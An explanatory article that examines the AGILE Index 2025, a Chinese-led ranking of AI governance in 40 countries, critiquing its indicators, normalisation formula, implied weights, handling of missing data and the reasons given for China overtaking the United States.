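# The AGILE Index 2025: a ranking of AI governance in 40 countries

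## What is the AGILE Index, and what did the 2025 edition change?

The AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index, or AGILE Index, ranks countries by how well they govern artificial intelligence. Yi Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation in Beijing, leads the team that started the project in 2023 and published the first edition in February 2024. The second edition, *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2025), came out in July 2025. It scored 40 countries, up from 14, and China replaced the United States in first place.

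The AGILE Index is a composite index, which combines many separate measurements into a single score. The best-known example is probably the United Nations' Human Development Index, which combines life expectancy, schooling and income. The *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026) combines evidence on government policy, the work of civil society groups and wider enabling conditions. Anyone building such an index has to decide what to measure, how to put patents and opinion polls on the same scale, what to do when a country has no data, and how much weight to give each measurement. These decisions have no single right answer, so two careful teams can rank the same countries quite differently.

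Zeng's team groups 43 indicators into 17 dimensions, and the dimensions into four broad pillars. The indicators are what the team measures in each country, such as the number of AI patents granted or whether the government has published an AI strategy.

### Who makes it

The 2025 report bears the names of four organizations: the Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, the Beijing Key Laboratory of Safe AI and Superalignment, and the Institute of Automation's International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance. Zeng heads or founded all four, and the twelve co-authors work at them.

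Zeng's advisory posts in China include seats on the National Governance Committee of Next Generation AI and on the AI ethics sub-committee of the National Science and Technology Ethics Committee. The 2025 report lists Zeng as a member of the UN's High-Level Advisory Body on AI and of expert groups at UNESCO and the World Health Organization, and as a senior fellow at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research.

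The National Science and Technology Major Project, a Chinese state programme, and the Beijing Municipal Science & Technology Commission funded the index. The team that produced it ranked China's AI governance first, and the team's leader sits on two national committees in the field. The team discloses both the grants and the posts, which don't prove bias but are a good reason to examine closely the choices made in building the index.

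### The design principle and the four pillars

Both editions start from the principle that "the level of governance should match the level of development." Under this principle, a country with a large AI industry needs more governance than one with hardly any, and rules and institutions should keep adapting as the technology changes.

The total score is an average of the four pillars, one of which is AI development itself, so a country gains points for a bigger AI sector whether or not its rules have kept pace. To see how well its rules match its AI development, one has to compare its pillar scores with each other. Zeng and colleagues do this when they call Ireland, Israel and New Zealand "Governance Shortfallers", countries where AI development has run ahead of policy.

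The first pillar, AI Development Level, measures how much AI a country produces and hosts. Its nine indicators include research papers, large AI systems, data centres, supercomputing power and private investment. The index uses both raw totals and figures relative to population or GDP, which gives small countries a chance to score well.

The second pillar, AI Governance Environment, has only four indicators. One is the number of AI incidents, which are recorded cases of an AI system causing or risking harm. More incidents lower a country's score. The other three describe how well the country is run in general and draw on existing indices such as the World Bank's Worldwide Governance Indicators and the UN's ranking of online government services.

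The third pillar, AI Governance Instruments, comes closest to what most people would mean by AI governance. Most of its 13 indicators are yes-or-no questions, such as whether the government has published an AI strategy and whether that strategy contains concrete plans. Others cover whether the country has a responsible body, a set of national principles, a procedure for assessing the impact of AI systems, and an AI law. Countries also get credit for signing international declarations and taking part in work on technical standards.

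The fourth, AI Governance Effectiveness, has the most indicators, 17. They include school mathematics scores, survey answers about trust in AI, the share of women among AI researchers, internet use among older people, open AI models released, and papers on AI governance. Good governance may well improve these things, but despite the name, none of the 17 indicators measures whether anyone enforces a law or whether harm from AI has gone down.

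The team cites an article of UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence to support each dimension. In 2025 it added references to UNESCO's Readiness Assessment Methodology, which gauges how prepared a country is. Some of the links are loose. For instance, the article cited to support counting papers and patents calls for countries to cooperate on AI across borders.

### The first edition and a sister index on safety

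*AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2024* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2025) assessed 14 countries on 39 indicators in 18 dimensions. The countries were the G7 (the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, France, Italy, Japan and Canada), five large emerging powers (Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa), Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. The United States ranked first and China second.

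Between the two editions, the team used the same framework to build a narrower index, the *Global Index for AI Safety*, published in February 2025. It covers 40 countries in six pillars and 12 dimensions, all concerned with safety: the security environment, national safety institutes, laws and technical frameworks, research, international participation, and preparation for existential risks, which could threaten humanity's survival. It has no pillar for the size of a country's AI industry.

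The order at the top was also different, with the United States first at 76.0, followed by the United Kingdom at 74.6 and China at 72.7. The team found no government with a strategy for existential risk. Any points in that pillar could come only from grades that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, had given to AI companies, and the highest grade was a D+.

### Which countries the 2025 edition covers

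The running text of the 2025 report names 34 of its 40 countries. All 34 also appear in the *Global Index for AI Safety*, which covers 40 as well, so the two lists are almost certainly the same:

| Region | Countries |
|---|---|
| Europe (17) | Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Netherlands, Norway, Poland, Portugal, Russia, Spain, Sweden, Switzerland, United Kingdom |
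| Asia and the Pacific (10) | Australia, China, India, Indonesia, Japan, Malaysia, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, Thailand |
| The Americas (8) | Argentina, Brazil, Canada, Chile, Colombia, Mexico, Peru, United States |
| Middle East (4) | Israel, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye, United Arab Emirates |
| Africa (1) | South Africa |

Zeng and colleagues say the sample spans income levels, regions and stages of technological development, but they don't explain how they chose the countries. The sample includes no countries from the World Bank's low-income class. The team divides the 40 countries into a high-income group and a group that combines the upper-middle and lower-middle-income classes. Because 17 of the countries are in Europe and only one is in Africa, an average over the sample does not represent the world well.

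### What came in and what went out

The 2025 edition increased the number of indicators from 39 to 43. A line-by-line comparison of the two indicator tables shows that it dropped six indicators, added nine, and split one in two.

| Pillar | 2024 | 2025 | Dropped | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Development Level | 9 | 9 | AI companies listed on stock exchanges | Development of information and communication technology |
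| AI Governance Environment | 3 | 4 | None | General level of digital development |
| AI Governance Instruments | 15 | 13 | Government budget for AI; regulatory sandboxes; consumer protection law covering AI | Whether the AI strategy has an ethical component |
| AI Governance Effectiveness | 12 | 17 | Gender ratio of graduates in AI-related subjects; reported AI projects for development goals | Public discussion of AI; expectations of AI use; trust in AI applications; gender ratio of internet use; young women who can program; papers on AI safety |

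(A regulatory sandbox is a scheme in which companies test a new product under a regulator's supervision. The indicator that split was access for disadvantaged groups, which became separate figures for older and for low-income internet users.)

Zeng and colleagues list nine new indicators, and their list differs from this table in one place. It includes public awareness of AI's impact, although the 2024 edition had an indicator with almost the same name, and omits public discussion of AI, a Google Trends measure with no counterpart in 2024. This looks like a mistake. They do not list the indicators they removed.

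The removed indicators on AI budgets and sandboxes were among the few in the third pillar that covered spending and schemes in operation, rather than only documents. Without them, the pillar's scores depend even more on whether a document exists.

The old edition also had a separate dimension for AI for the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, with one indicator for research papers and another for projects. The 2025 edition keeps the papers indicator as one of three under governance research and drops the projects indicator. The United States accounted for 43% of the documented projects in 2024, while China's share of projects was noticeably smaller than its share of papers.

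The 2025 edition also changed how it scores legislation. In 2024, a country got no credit under the main indicator for laws passed by a regional bloc. It now gets full marks for a regional law that it applies, so members of the European Union get credit for the EU's AI Act. A draft of a comprehensive national law now earns half marks. Laws on a single field, such as self-driving cars or generative AI, now have their own indicator; the 2024 edition grouped partial laws with bills close to adoption.

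The team changed much of the data behind the indicators. It reports adding more than 20 data sources, and it appears to have stopped using the Global AI Index, which is produced by Tortoise Media, a British news company. In 2024, 14 of the 39 indicators drew at least partly on that index. None of the 43 indicators in 2025 does. Three of the six dropped indicators had no other source, which may be why they were dropped.

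The first edition used a survey, with help from local experts, to answer questions about strategies, bodies and laws, while the second uses public documents. Outsiders can check these more easily than a survey, but with 40 countries and a few dozen languages, the results presumably depend more on what researchers in Beijing could find and read than the survey results did.

### Why the two editions are hard to compare

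The clearest example is the share of AI research that deals with governance. In the 2024 edition, Zeng and colleagues put it at 3 to 4% of all AI publications in the 14 countries. In the 2025 edition, they give about 14% for 2024 and say that researchers are turning towards governance. A reader comparing the two figures would conclude that the share had roughly quadrupled.

It had not. The newer report puts the 2020 figure at 10.4%, three times what the older report found for much the same period. Most of the gap comes from how the team identifies governance papers. For the first edition, it searched titles and abstracts for words such as "governance", "policy" or "ethics", then used a language model to group the results and remove irrelevant ones. For the second, it searched only titles, using a list that includes "transparency", "privacy" and "for human". That search would pick up a purely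 technical paper on privacy-preserving machine learning, and the team describes no step for removing false hits.

The rise from 10.4% to about 14% was measured with one method, so it is better evidence of a trend, though only in titles that contain those words. The older figure of 3 to 4% is also inconsistent with other numbers in the 2024 report. The report counts over 140,000 governance papers, which at that share would imply about four million AI papers, but elsewhere it puts the total for the 14 countries at about one million.

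The first edition counted more than two million AI professionals in 14 countries, while the 2025 edition counted about 420,000 researchers in 40. The count fell because the 2025 edition included only people who had published an AI paper in the year to March 2025.

Total scores are also hard to compare between editions because the team grades many raw figures against the sample average, so adding 26 countries changed the scores of the original 14 even where nothing in those countries had changed. A three-point fall from 2024 to 2025 therefore need not mean that a country did worse. Zeng and colleagues limit their year-on-year comparisons to indicators with consistent definitions. For total scores, they compare the relative order of the original 14. This is safer than comparing points, but changes in the order can still reflect both real changes and changes in method.

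### Versions and later work

The team released the 2025 report as a pre-release on 8 July 2025, with a warning that the final version might contain updates. According to Zeng and colleagues' entry on the preprint server arXiv, they posted it there on 10 July and replaced it with a second version on 30 July. The entry doesn't list what changed, including whether the scores did, so anyone quoting a score should give the version it comes from. The 2024 report was posted to arXiv in February 2025, a year after its release, and its fourth version dates from 17 July 2025, a week after the new edition was posted.

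Zeng has since co-led a comparison of countries separate from the AGILE Index, the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026), with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. It lists Zeng at both Renmin University of China and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and its writing group includes several AGILE Index authors. The report assesses how ready 24 countries are to govern the most capable AI systems, using 22 indicators and data up to 31 August 2026. Its authors ask readers not to treat the results as a ranking.

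## How is a country's score calculated?

Zeng's team collects data for the 43 indicators, converts the values to a common scale of 0 to 100, and fills in missing values. It then averages the indicators into dimension scores, the dimension scores into pillar scores, and the four pillar scores into the country's total score.

### Three kinds of evidence

About 23 of the 43 indicators come from databases, surveys and indices that other organizations publish. These sources include the World Intellectual Property Organization's patent records, the TOP500 list of supercomputers, and Stanford University's figures for private investment in AI.

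For another eight, the team counted papers, code and AI models itself. It took the papers from DBLP, a database of computer science publications. A paper counted as AI research if it appeared in an AI journal or conference, or its title contained a term such as "neural networks". The code came from GitHub, and the models and datasets came from Hugging Face, two websites where developers share their work.

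The remaining 12 are the team's judgments from public documents, mostly answers to yes-or-no questions. Some questions are fairly demanding. For instance, an AI strategy gets credit for an implementation plan only if it includes measurable targets or specific, practical measures. Other questions no longer distinguish between countries. Zeng and colleagues found that all 40 had published a national AI strategy, so every country gets 100 on that indicator.

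For 12 indicators, the team scores both a country's total and a ratio, such as patents per person or investment relative to GDP, and averages the two scores. A country with a 5 for its total and a 3 for its ratio gets a 4 for that indicator.

### Putting the figures on one scale

The basic formula is:

score = 25 × (x − mean) / σ + 50

Here x is the country's raw figure, the mean is the average of all countries in the sample, and σ is the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the countries are. A country at the average gets 50, and each standard deviation above or below it adds or takes away 25 points. Scores cannot go below 0 or above 100, so a country more than two standard deviations above the average gets 100.

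Zeng and colleagues call σ the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, in both editions. This must be a slip, because their worked example in the 2024 edition uses the standard deviation. The example concerns the number of important machine learning systems in each of the 14 countries. China had 44, the mean was 32.1 and the standard deviation was 67.0, which gives China the printed score of 54. With the variance, China would have scored 50 and the United States, with 255 systems, only 51.

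The basic formula has two flaws in this example. The American figure is so large that the other countries' scores end up close together, and a country with no systems still gets 38. For data like these, the index uses a variant called "percentile-fit normalization". It scores all the countries, sets aside those at the top, and scores the rest again against each other, repeating this until there are four groups.

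Neither edition describes the variant in much detail, but the worked figures fit the following procedure. Countries that score above 75 in the first round keep their score, and only the United States does so. The team then rescores the other 13, multiplies the results by three quarters, and makes any result above 50 final. It repeats this for the remaining ten with a maximum of 50, and for the last seven with a maximum of 25.

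| Country | Systems | Basic formula | Percentile-fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 255 | 100 | 100 |
| United Kingdom | 54 | 58 | 74 |
| China | 44 | 54 | 65 |
| Germany | 17 | 44 | 49 |
| Singapore | 6 | 40 | 27 |
| Japan | 2 | 39 | 15 |
| Brazil | 0 | 38 | 0 |

The variant separates the smaller producers much better, but it also lets small differences have a large effect on scores. For example, four systems put Singapore 12 points ahead of Japan.

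Both methods score countries relative to each other, so adding 26 countries could change every total. If 26 countries without any such systems had joined the 14 in the example, the mean would have fallen to 11.3 and the standard deviation to 41.7. China's score under the basic formula would have risen from 54 to 70, even though its number of systems had not changed.

### How much each indicator counts

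The team does not assign weights to individual indicators. Because it averages at each level, an indicator's weight depends on how many others share its dimension and how many dimensions share its pillar. Each pillar makes up 25% of the total, and the rest follows by division:

| Pillar | Dimensions | Weight of each dimension | Weight of each indicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Development Level | 3 | 8.3% | 2.1% to 4.2% |
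| AI Governance Environment | 2 | 12.5% | 12.5% for AI incidents, 4.2% for the other three |
| AI Governance Instruments | 7 | 3.6% | 0.9% to 3.6% |
| AI Governance Effectiveness | 5 | 5.0% | 1.0% to 2.5% |

AI incidents are the only indicator in their dimension, so they make up 12.5% of the total score. A country that goes from no AI law to a comprehensive one gains only about 1.2 points out of 100, because that indicator shares a dimension with two others and a pillar with six other dimensions. Private investment in AI, at 4.2%, counts for more than all three indicators of AI legislation together. It seems unlikely that anyone chose these proportions deliberately for an index of AI governance.

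The table's figures are approximate. After averaging the indicators in a dimension, the team applied the basic formula again to bring the dimension's mean to 50, except where the scores came from "survey indicators and tools", a phrase that presumably covers most of the third pillar. This extra step widens or narrows the gaps between countries, so a point on an affected indicator can be worth more or less than the table shows.

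It is also unclear how widely the team applied this step. If they had applied it throughout the first pillar, the average score for that pillar should be close to 50. But Zeng and colleagues report averages of 48 for high-income countries and 24 for the others, so the average for all 40 must lie between those two figures. In the second pillar, the same two groups average 71 and 72.

A pillar's influence on the ranking also depends on how much countries' scores on it differ. Scores range from 9.2 to 94.2 for AI development (the first pillar) and from 10.7 to 99.9 for governance instruments (the third), but they vary less in the other two. AI development and governance instruments therefore influence the ranking more than their 25% weights imply.

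### How the team scores AI laws

On the main legislation indicator, a country gets 100 if a comprehensive national AI law is in force. It gets 50 if it has published a draft or passed a law that is not yet in force, and 0 otherwise. Indonesia gets 0 because it had planned a law but not published a draft. Statutes, executive orders and court precedents all count if they are binding, apply nationwide and deal with AI in general. A country also gets 100 if it applies a regional law, but it gets no points for a regional law that is still a draft.

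South Korea passed its Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence in December 2024, to take effect in January 2026. Based on data as of March 2025, the country scores 50.

EU members get 100 because the AI Act entered into force in August 2024. But by March 2025 only a small part of it applied, mainly its bans on certain uses of AI and a duty on companies to make sure their staff understand the AI they work with. Under the original timetable, the rules for general-purpose models would apply from August 2025 and most of the rest from August 2026. In March 2025, most of the new duties for companies in both Germany and South Korea had not yet taken effect, but Germany got twice South Korea's score. The difference adds about 0.6 points to Germany's total.

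Norway's score looks like a mistake. Zeng and colleagues include Norway among the countries enforcing the AI Act, but it belongs to the European Economic Area (EEA), not the EU. A new EU law applies in Norway only after a joint committee adds it to the EEA Agreement and Norway brings it into national law. Neither had happened by March 2025. The Norwegian government sent out its own draft AI law for consultation at the end of June 2025, three months too late to count. Under the team's rules, Norway should have got 0, so its total is probably about 1.2 points too high.

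### What happens when data are missing

If a country's figure is missing but was available the year before, the team multiplies the earlier figure by the indicator's average growth across all countries. Otherwise, the team uses the country's other scores, filling a gap within an indicator from the rest of that indicator, a missing indicator from the rest of its dimension, and a missing dimension from the rest of its pillar. The first edition instead used the average score of countries that ranked close by.

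Suppose a dimension has three indicators, and a country scores 40 and 60 on two of them and has no data for the third. The team fills in the average of the two scores, 50, so the overall average stays at 50. This has the same effect as dropping the missing indicator and giving its weight to the other two, which is reasonable if all three measure much the same thing.

Data for some indicators are often missing. Four indicators, worth about 5.4% of the total, draw at least partly on the *AI Monitor*, a survey of 23,685 people in 32 countries by the polling company Ipsos (2024). If the AGILE Index covers the same 40 countries as its sister index on safety, eight of them have no Ipsos data: Denmark, Finland, Israel, Norway, Portugal, Russia, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. For these eight, two of the four indicators of social acceptance, including trust in AI, have no source. The index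 has to fill the gaps using the dimension's remaining data, an OECD figure on public attitudes and a survey of businesses, so companies' interest in using AI can end up standing in for the public's trust in it.

The OECD's figures cause a similar problem, because they mainly cover its members, and 13 of the 40 countries are not members. Three of the five inclusivity indicators rely on the OECD alone: programming skills among young women, internet use among older people, and internet use among people with low incomes. The other two measure gender balance among AI researchers and internet users. Thailand, China, Indonesia and Singapore, none of which belongs to the OECD, score best on gender balance among researchers. Where the OECD has no figures for them, the index also uses their good gender-balance scores as their scores for internet use among older and poorer people.

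### Weak proxies

The incident count matters most because of its weight. It combines several databases, including the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, which finds incidents by scanning the news. Countries with a large and free press will tend to have more recorded incidents for the same amount of harm. The monitor's figures, as given in the *Global Index for AI Safety*, rose from 366 incidents in 2022 to 3,902 in 2023. Both the use of AI and the number of journalists writing about it grew quickly after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and the count doesn't show how much of the rise came from each.

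The indicator also gives governments an odd incentive not to make companies report incidents publicly, because such a requirement would probably lower their scores. The World Internet Conference's 2026 report, which Zeng co-led, instead treats incident reporting as a sign of readiness. It found reasonably stable reporting arrangements in only six of 24 countries.

The AGILE Index 2025 measures the public's AI literacy using the number of learners on Coursera, an online course provider, and mathematics scores from PISA, the OECD's test of 15-year-olds. PISA is a good test of school mathematics, but its scores are weak evidence of whether adults understand AI. Its coverage is also incomplete. China's 2018 results come from four of its more prosperous provinces and cities, and China has no results for 2022. India and South Africa took part in neither round.

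The AGILE Index 2025 measures business adoption with a survey that IBM published in 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Much of what companies now do with AI started later, so the survey was badly out of date by July 2025.

The survey data on public opinion are more recent, but it's debatable whether they measure good governance. Ipsos found that 83% of respondents in China thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% in the United States. People may trust AI because their government regulates it well, or because they have heard little about the risks. Ipsos also warns that its respondents in 13 countries, including China, are more urban, educated or affluent than the population. The team measures "positive or neutral anticipation" partly by whether people agree that AI "will profoundly change my daily life", but someone who dreads that change would agree too.

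Some of the team's own counts look strange. Zeng and colleagues credit Norway with 58,525 contributions to the 1,000 most popular AI projects on GitHub, nearly as many as China's 62,789. Norway has only about 5.6 million people, so a handful of very active developers or automated accounts may well explain this. The team says it counted open AI models from Hugging Face's top 1,000, but it reports 2,014 for China alone.

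### Does the total follow the index's own principle?

Zeng and colleagues explain in the 2024 edition that matching governance to development should prevent two failures. Too little governance lets AI harm society, and too much stifles innovation. Here are three invented countries, one for each failure and one in balance:

| Country | Development | Environment | Instruments | Effectiveness | Total |
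|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: large AI industry, few rules | 90 | 60 | 30 | 60 | 60 |
| B: in balance | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| C: small AI industry, many rules | 30 | 60 | 90 | 60 | 60 |

All three get 60, so the total doesn't measure whether governance matches development. If country B's development score rose to 80 and nothing else changed, its governance would have fallen behind its development, but its total would rise to 65.

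Any index that averages scores can hide a serious weakness in this way. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) admits that a country whose government seriously misuses AI may still do fairly well on its other dimensions. A geometric mean, which the Human Development Index has used since 2010, would help a little. It multiplies the scores instead of adding them, so a low score in one pillar lowers the overall score more. Countries A and C would get about 56, and B would stay at 60. But it would lower the score of any country with uneven pillar scores, whether or not the gap was between development and governance.

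Including development in the score roughly doubles the gap between high-income countries and the rest. The pillar averages in the 2025 edition imply an average total of 55 for high-income countries and 45 for the others. Without the first pillar, that 10-point gap would shrink to about 5. The full effect of development is larger, because the other pillars also contain some measures of it. The fourth, for example, gives credit for the number of papers on AI governance, which is bound to be higher in countries that publish a lot about AI.

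The AGILE Index gives two reasons for including development. The first is that new risks appear as a country's AI sector grows, so nobody can judge whether its governance is adequate without knowing how large the sector is. The second is that governance needs development as a foundation. As evidence, the 2024 edition reports that countries with a higher GDP per person tend to have higher total scores.

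The second argument is partly circular. Richer countries tend to have more AI research, investment and computing power, which make up a quarter of the total score, so some correlation between wealth and the score would appear even if wealth had no effect on governance. The first argument is sound, but it supports comparing development with governance, not adding the two together.

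## Which countries rank highest, and why did China overtake the United States?

China ranks first in the 2025 edition and the United States second. Zeng and colleagues sort the 40 countries into three tiers by total score. The first tier, above 60 points out of 100, includes China, the United States and Germany. The second, from 50 to 60, includes the Netherlands, the United Arab Emirates and Sweden. The third contains all the countries below 50.

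The report gives countries' exact totals only in images of a chart and a table. Its text doesn't state any country's total or the size of China's lead. It mentions large moves by Singapore and Canada, which ranked third and fourth in 2024, but not their direction. Brazil and South Africa, at the bottom of the original 14, barely moved relative to the others.

China ranks first even though Zeng and colleagues place it towards the lower end of the 40 countries on indicators of general quality of government. Its strengths are in the other pillars. China holds 65% of the generative AI patents granted between 1997 and 2023, against about 12% for the United States, and its public is among the most trusting of AI. The United States leads in supercomputing, data centres, private investment and newly funded AI companies.

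Scores on governance instruments range from 10.7 to 99.9. Every country in the index has an AI strategy, so the lowest scorer probably has little more than that and a few signatures on international declarations. The highest scorer is probably France. Only France, Japan and South Korea took part in every international initiative the index counts, and Japan and South Korea had no comprehensive AI law in force, which would have limited their scores to about 97.6.

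### Rich and poor countries

Countries with a higher GDP per person tend to score higher. The averages for the two income groups show where the difference comes from:

| Pillar | High-income countries | Other countries | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Development Level | 48 | 24 | +24 |
| AI Governance Environment | 71 | 72 | −1 |
| AI Governance Instruments | 58 | 38 | +20 |
| AI Governance Effectiveness | 43 | 46 | −3 |
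| Total, as the average of the four | 55 | 45 | +10 |

In the second pillar, a country's wealth has two opposite effects on its score, which nearly cancel out. Rich countries such as Denmark and Finland do best on general quality of government and digital services, while poorer countries have fewer recorded AI incidents, presumably because they use less AI and have fewer journalists writing about it.

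In the 2024 edition, high-income countries led on this pillar by nine points, but the comparison group was only Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. The group now includes countries such as Peru, Thailand and Malaysia, and presumably no longer includes Russia, which the World Bank moved to its high-income class in July 2024. These changes in membership alone may have erased the lead, without any change in how countries govern AI.

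Poorer countries' small advantage in the fourth pillar comes largely from opinion surveys. People in China, Indonesia, Thailand and Mexico trust AI more than people in Sweden, the United States, France, Belgium and Canada, and awareness of AI tends to fall as incomes rise. Richer countries generally do better on internet use among older and poorer people, which offsets some of that advantage. Zeng and colleagues give no margins of error, and differences of one and three points are too small to conclude much from.

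### The four types of country

Zeng and colleagues also divide the countries into four types by the pattern of their pillar scores. The text names 12 countries as examples:

| Type | Pattern | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| All-round Leaders | High and even scores in all four pillars | United States, Singapore, China, United Kingdom |
| Governance Overachievers | Strong environment and instruments, weaker AI development and effectiveness | France, South Korea, Canada |
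| Governance Shortfallers | AI development ahead of governance instruments | Ireland, Israel, New Zealand |
| Foundation Seekers | Lower scores in all four pillars, especially development and instruments | India, South Africa |

The AGILE Index 2025 gives no cut-off scores and describes no statistical method for grouping countries, so readers can't check whether a country near the boundary between two groups is in the right one.

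Some placements are also hard to reconcile with other results. The 2024 edition singled out China, the United States and the United Kingdom for low scores on governance environment. In 2025 all three are classed as having even scores, although the United States still accounts for more than a quarter of recorded AI incidents. India came second of 14 on effectiveness in 2024, with 66 points, and is now an example of a country that scores low on everything. This change probably has more to do with the new indicators and the larger sample than with Indian governance, which seems unlikely to have worsened so much in a year.

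"Overachiever" is also an odd word for France or Canada in an index that warns against too much governance as well as too little.

### The official explanation for the change at the top

In 2024 the United States led China by 72.3 to 68.5. Zeng and colleagues attribute the United States' fall mainly to a "more lenient policy trend on AI legislation", citing the repeal of Executive Order 14110 as an example. They write that China moved up with "more consistent and stable AI governance policies".

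President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, directed federal agencies to act on AI safety and security, civil rights, procurement and the government's own use of AI (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026, *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*). President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 and replaced it with Executive Order 14179, which called for a plan to strengthen American leadership and remove barriers to AI development.

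According to Zeng and colleagues, the United States lost points because it was now only drafting comprehensive legislation. Under their rules, that means a fall from 100 to 50 on the main legislation indicator. The implied weights show how much this and other possible losses would have cost:

| Possible loss for the United States | Points off the total |
|---|---|
| Main legislation indicator falls from 100 to 50 | 0.6 |
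| Main legislation indicator falls from 100 to 0 | 1.2 |
| No more credit for impact assessment | 3.6 |
| No more credit for national AI principles | 3.6 |

The loss the team describes is worth 0.6 points, about a sixth of the American lead in 2024. Even a fall to zero would have left the United States with most of that lead.

The repeal could have had a much larger effect if the team had also withdrawn credit for impact assessment or principles, since each is the only indicator in its dimension. Legislation and impact assessment together would account for 4.2 points, enough to erase the lead. But Zeng and colleagues mention only legislation, and there was little reason to withdraw credit for the other two. The White House budget office's March 2024 rules, which required agencies to assess the impact of certain AI systems, stayed in place until April 2025, and the rules that replaced them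 kept the requirement for high-impact systems. Trump's December 2020 order on trustworthy AI in government, which sets out principles, was also still in force.

It is unclear whether the United States lost the 0.6 points. In the scoring appendix, Zeng and colleagues give it 100 on this indicator for having comprehensive AI laws in force and others in development, but in the main text they write that it lost points on the same indicator. Perhaps they wrote the appendix before the repeal and forgot to update it.

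A score of 100 for the United States would be easy to defend under the team's rules, which allow executive orders and measures that develop AI as well as those that govern it. Executive Order 14179 is binding on federal agencies, applies nationally and deals with AI in general, so it seems to qualify as much as the order it replaced. The National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which coordinates federal AI research, also seems to qualify. The indicator doesn't measure strictness, so both can count even though it is hard to call either one strict regulation.

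China can't have outscored the United States here, because Zeng and colleagues list it among the countries still drafting a comprehensive law. It therefore scored at most 50, the same as the United States on the less favourable reading. Even 50 may be too high, because Chinese legal scholars had published draft laws by March 2025 but the government had not, and Indonesia, which had plans but no draft, got 0.

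China's steadier policy, the second half of the explanation, has no obvious effect on the score, because none of the 43 indicators measures stability. China's main AI rules also predate the first edition. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) lists regulations on recommendation algorithms from 2022 and on synthetic media and generative AI from 2023, and describes the generative AI rules as the world's first binding ones. Keeping these regulations in place would have preserved China's existing points but could not have added any. They do count under the new indicator for laws on a single field, but so does American legislation on self-driving cars.

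### Other possible explanations

Several changes in method could have changed the two countries' scores by more than the repeal did. The incident indicator, which makes up 12.5% of the total, could have had the largest effect. A 30-point change in either country's score on it would be enough to cancel the 2024 lead. The 26 new countries, most of them with small AI industries, must have changed the average for this indicator a great deal, but without the scores it is impossible to tell which of the two countries gained.

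The new survey questions almost certainly helped China, which scores near the top on public attitudes to AI, while the United States scores near the bottom. These attitudes made up about 2.1% of the total score in 2024, and adding questions on trust and expectations raised their share to 3.75% in 2025. If China is 60 points ahead of the United States on these questions, the extra weight alone shifts the gap between their total scores by about one point in China's favor.

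The treatment of missing data may also have helped China. Its good gender balance among AI researchers can stand in for missing OECD figures on three inclusivity indicators, which together make up 3% of the total score. The United States has actual figures for these indicators, and Zeng and colleagues single it out for having lower internet use among older and poorer people than its wealth would suggest.

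The larger sample also tends to narrow the American lead in AI development. On the 2024 figures for large AI systems, adding 26 countries that have none would raise China's score from 65 to about 75 and leave the United States at 100. If the gap narrowed by 10 points on each of the five indicators where the United States is far ahead, its overall lead would shrink by about 0.8 points. On patents, where China is ahead, the larger sample would help the United States.

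At least one American decision did lower the country's score. In February 2025 the United States refused to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit, one of nine international documents and initiatives on the team's list. If all nine count equally, the United States lost about 0.2 points by refusing.

Together, these effects could easily exceed 3.8 points, but they are estimates of what could have happened. Establishing what did happen would require both countries' indicator scores from both editions or, better, a recalculation of the 2024 results with the 2025 indicators and all 40 countries. The recalculation might show that China would already have been first in 2024. Zeng and colleagues don't report one, and without it the change at the top is weak evidence that American AI governance got worse or that China's improved. In July 2026, China Daily's *Report ranks nation second after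 US* covered another Chinese index of 40 countries, which still ranked the United States first.

### Incidents, laws and open models

The report's more specific findings don't depend on how the total score is calculated. Recorded AI incidents rose by 104% in 2024, an increase of about 4,000, after rising more than tenfold in 2023. The 2024 increase was 80% in the United States and larger elsewhere, so the American share fell from 31% to 27%. Half of all incidents concerned security, human rights or privacy.

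Zeng and colleagues count 26 countries that have comprehensive AI laws or are preparing them. Fourteen of these are counted because of the EU's AI Act. They appear to be the 13 EU members in the sample plus Norway, which should not have been counted. Among the other 12, South Korea had passed its own law, and most of the rest, including Japan, Peru and Türkiye, were still drafting theirs. Only 11 countries had laws on a particular field of AI, mainly self-driving cars and generative AI, while 24 had data protection laws that deal with AI.

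South Africa, which had no AI strategy in the first edition, now has one. Countries outside the sample are adopting them too. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that emerging economies adopted more than half of the new AI strategies in 2024.

China produced 50.3% of the influential open AI models on Hugging Face that the team traced to the 40 countries, about twice the United States' 24.8%. The two countries are almost level in datasets, with 922 for the United States and 912 for China.

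The model count comes from a list of models trending in March 2025, two months after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model and set off a burst of interest in Chinese AI. A list from another month might look quite different. The count also doesn't measure how capable the models are. By mid-2026, the leading Chinese systems were still three to eight months behind the best closed American ones, according to assessments that Prabhakar and colleagues cite.

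### How the law has changed since March 2025

The index's data stop around March 2025, and AI law has changed since then. The United States published its AI Action Plan in July 2025, with more than 90 actions on innovation, infrastructure, government adoption and international policy. Prabhakar and colleagues found that the country still had no comprehensive federal AI statute as of 15 August 2026. Many of the binding American rules come from the states, whose laws the AGILE Index doesn't count.

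The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. Regulation 2026/1744 then changed the dates for several duties on high-risk systems. Neither change would affect an EU member's score, because every member already had full marks.

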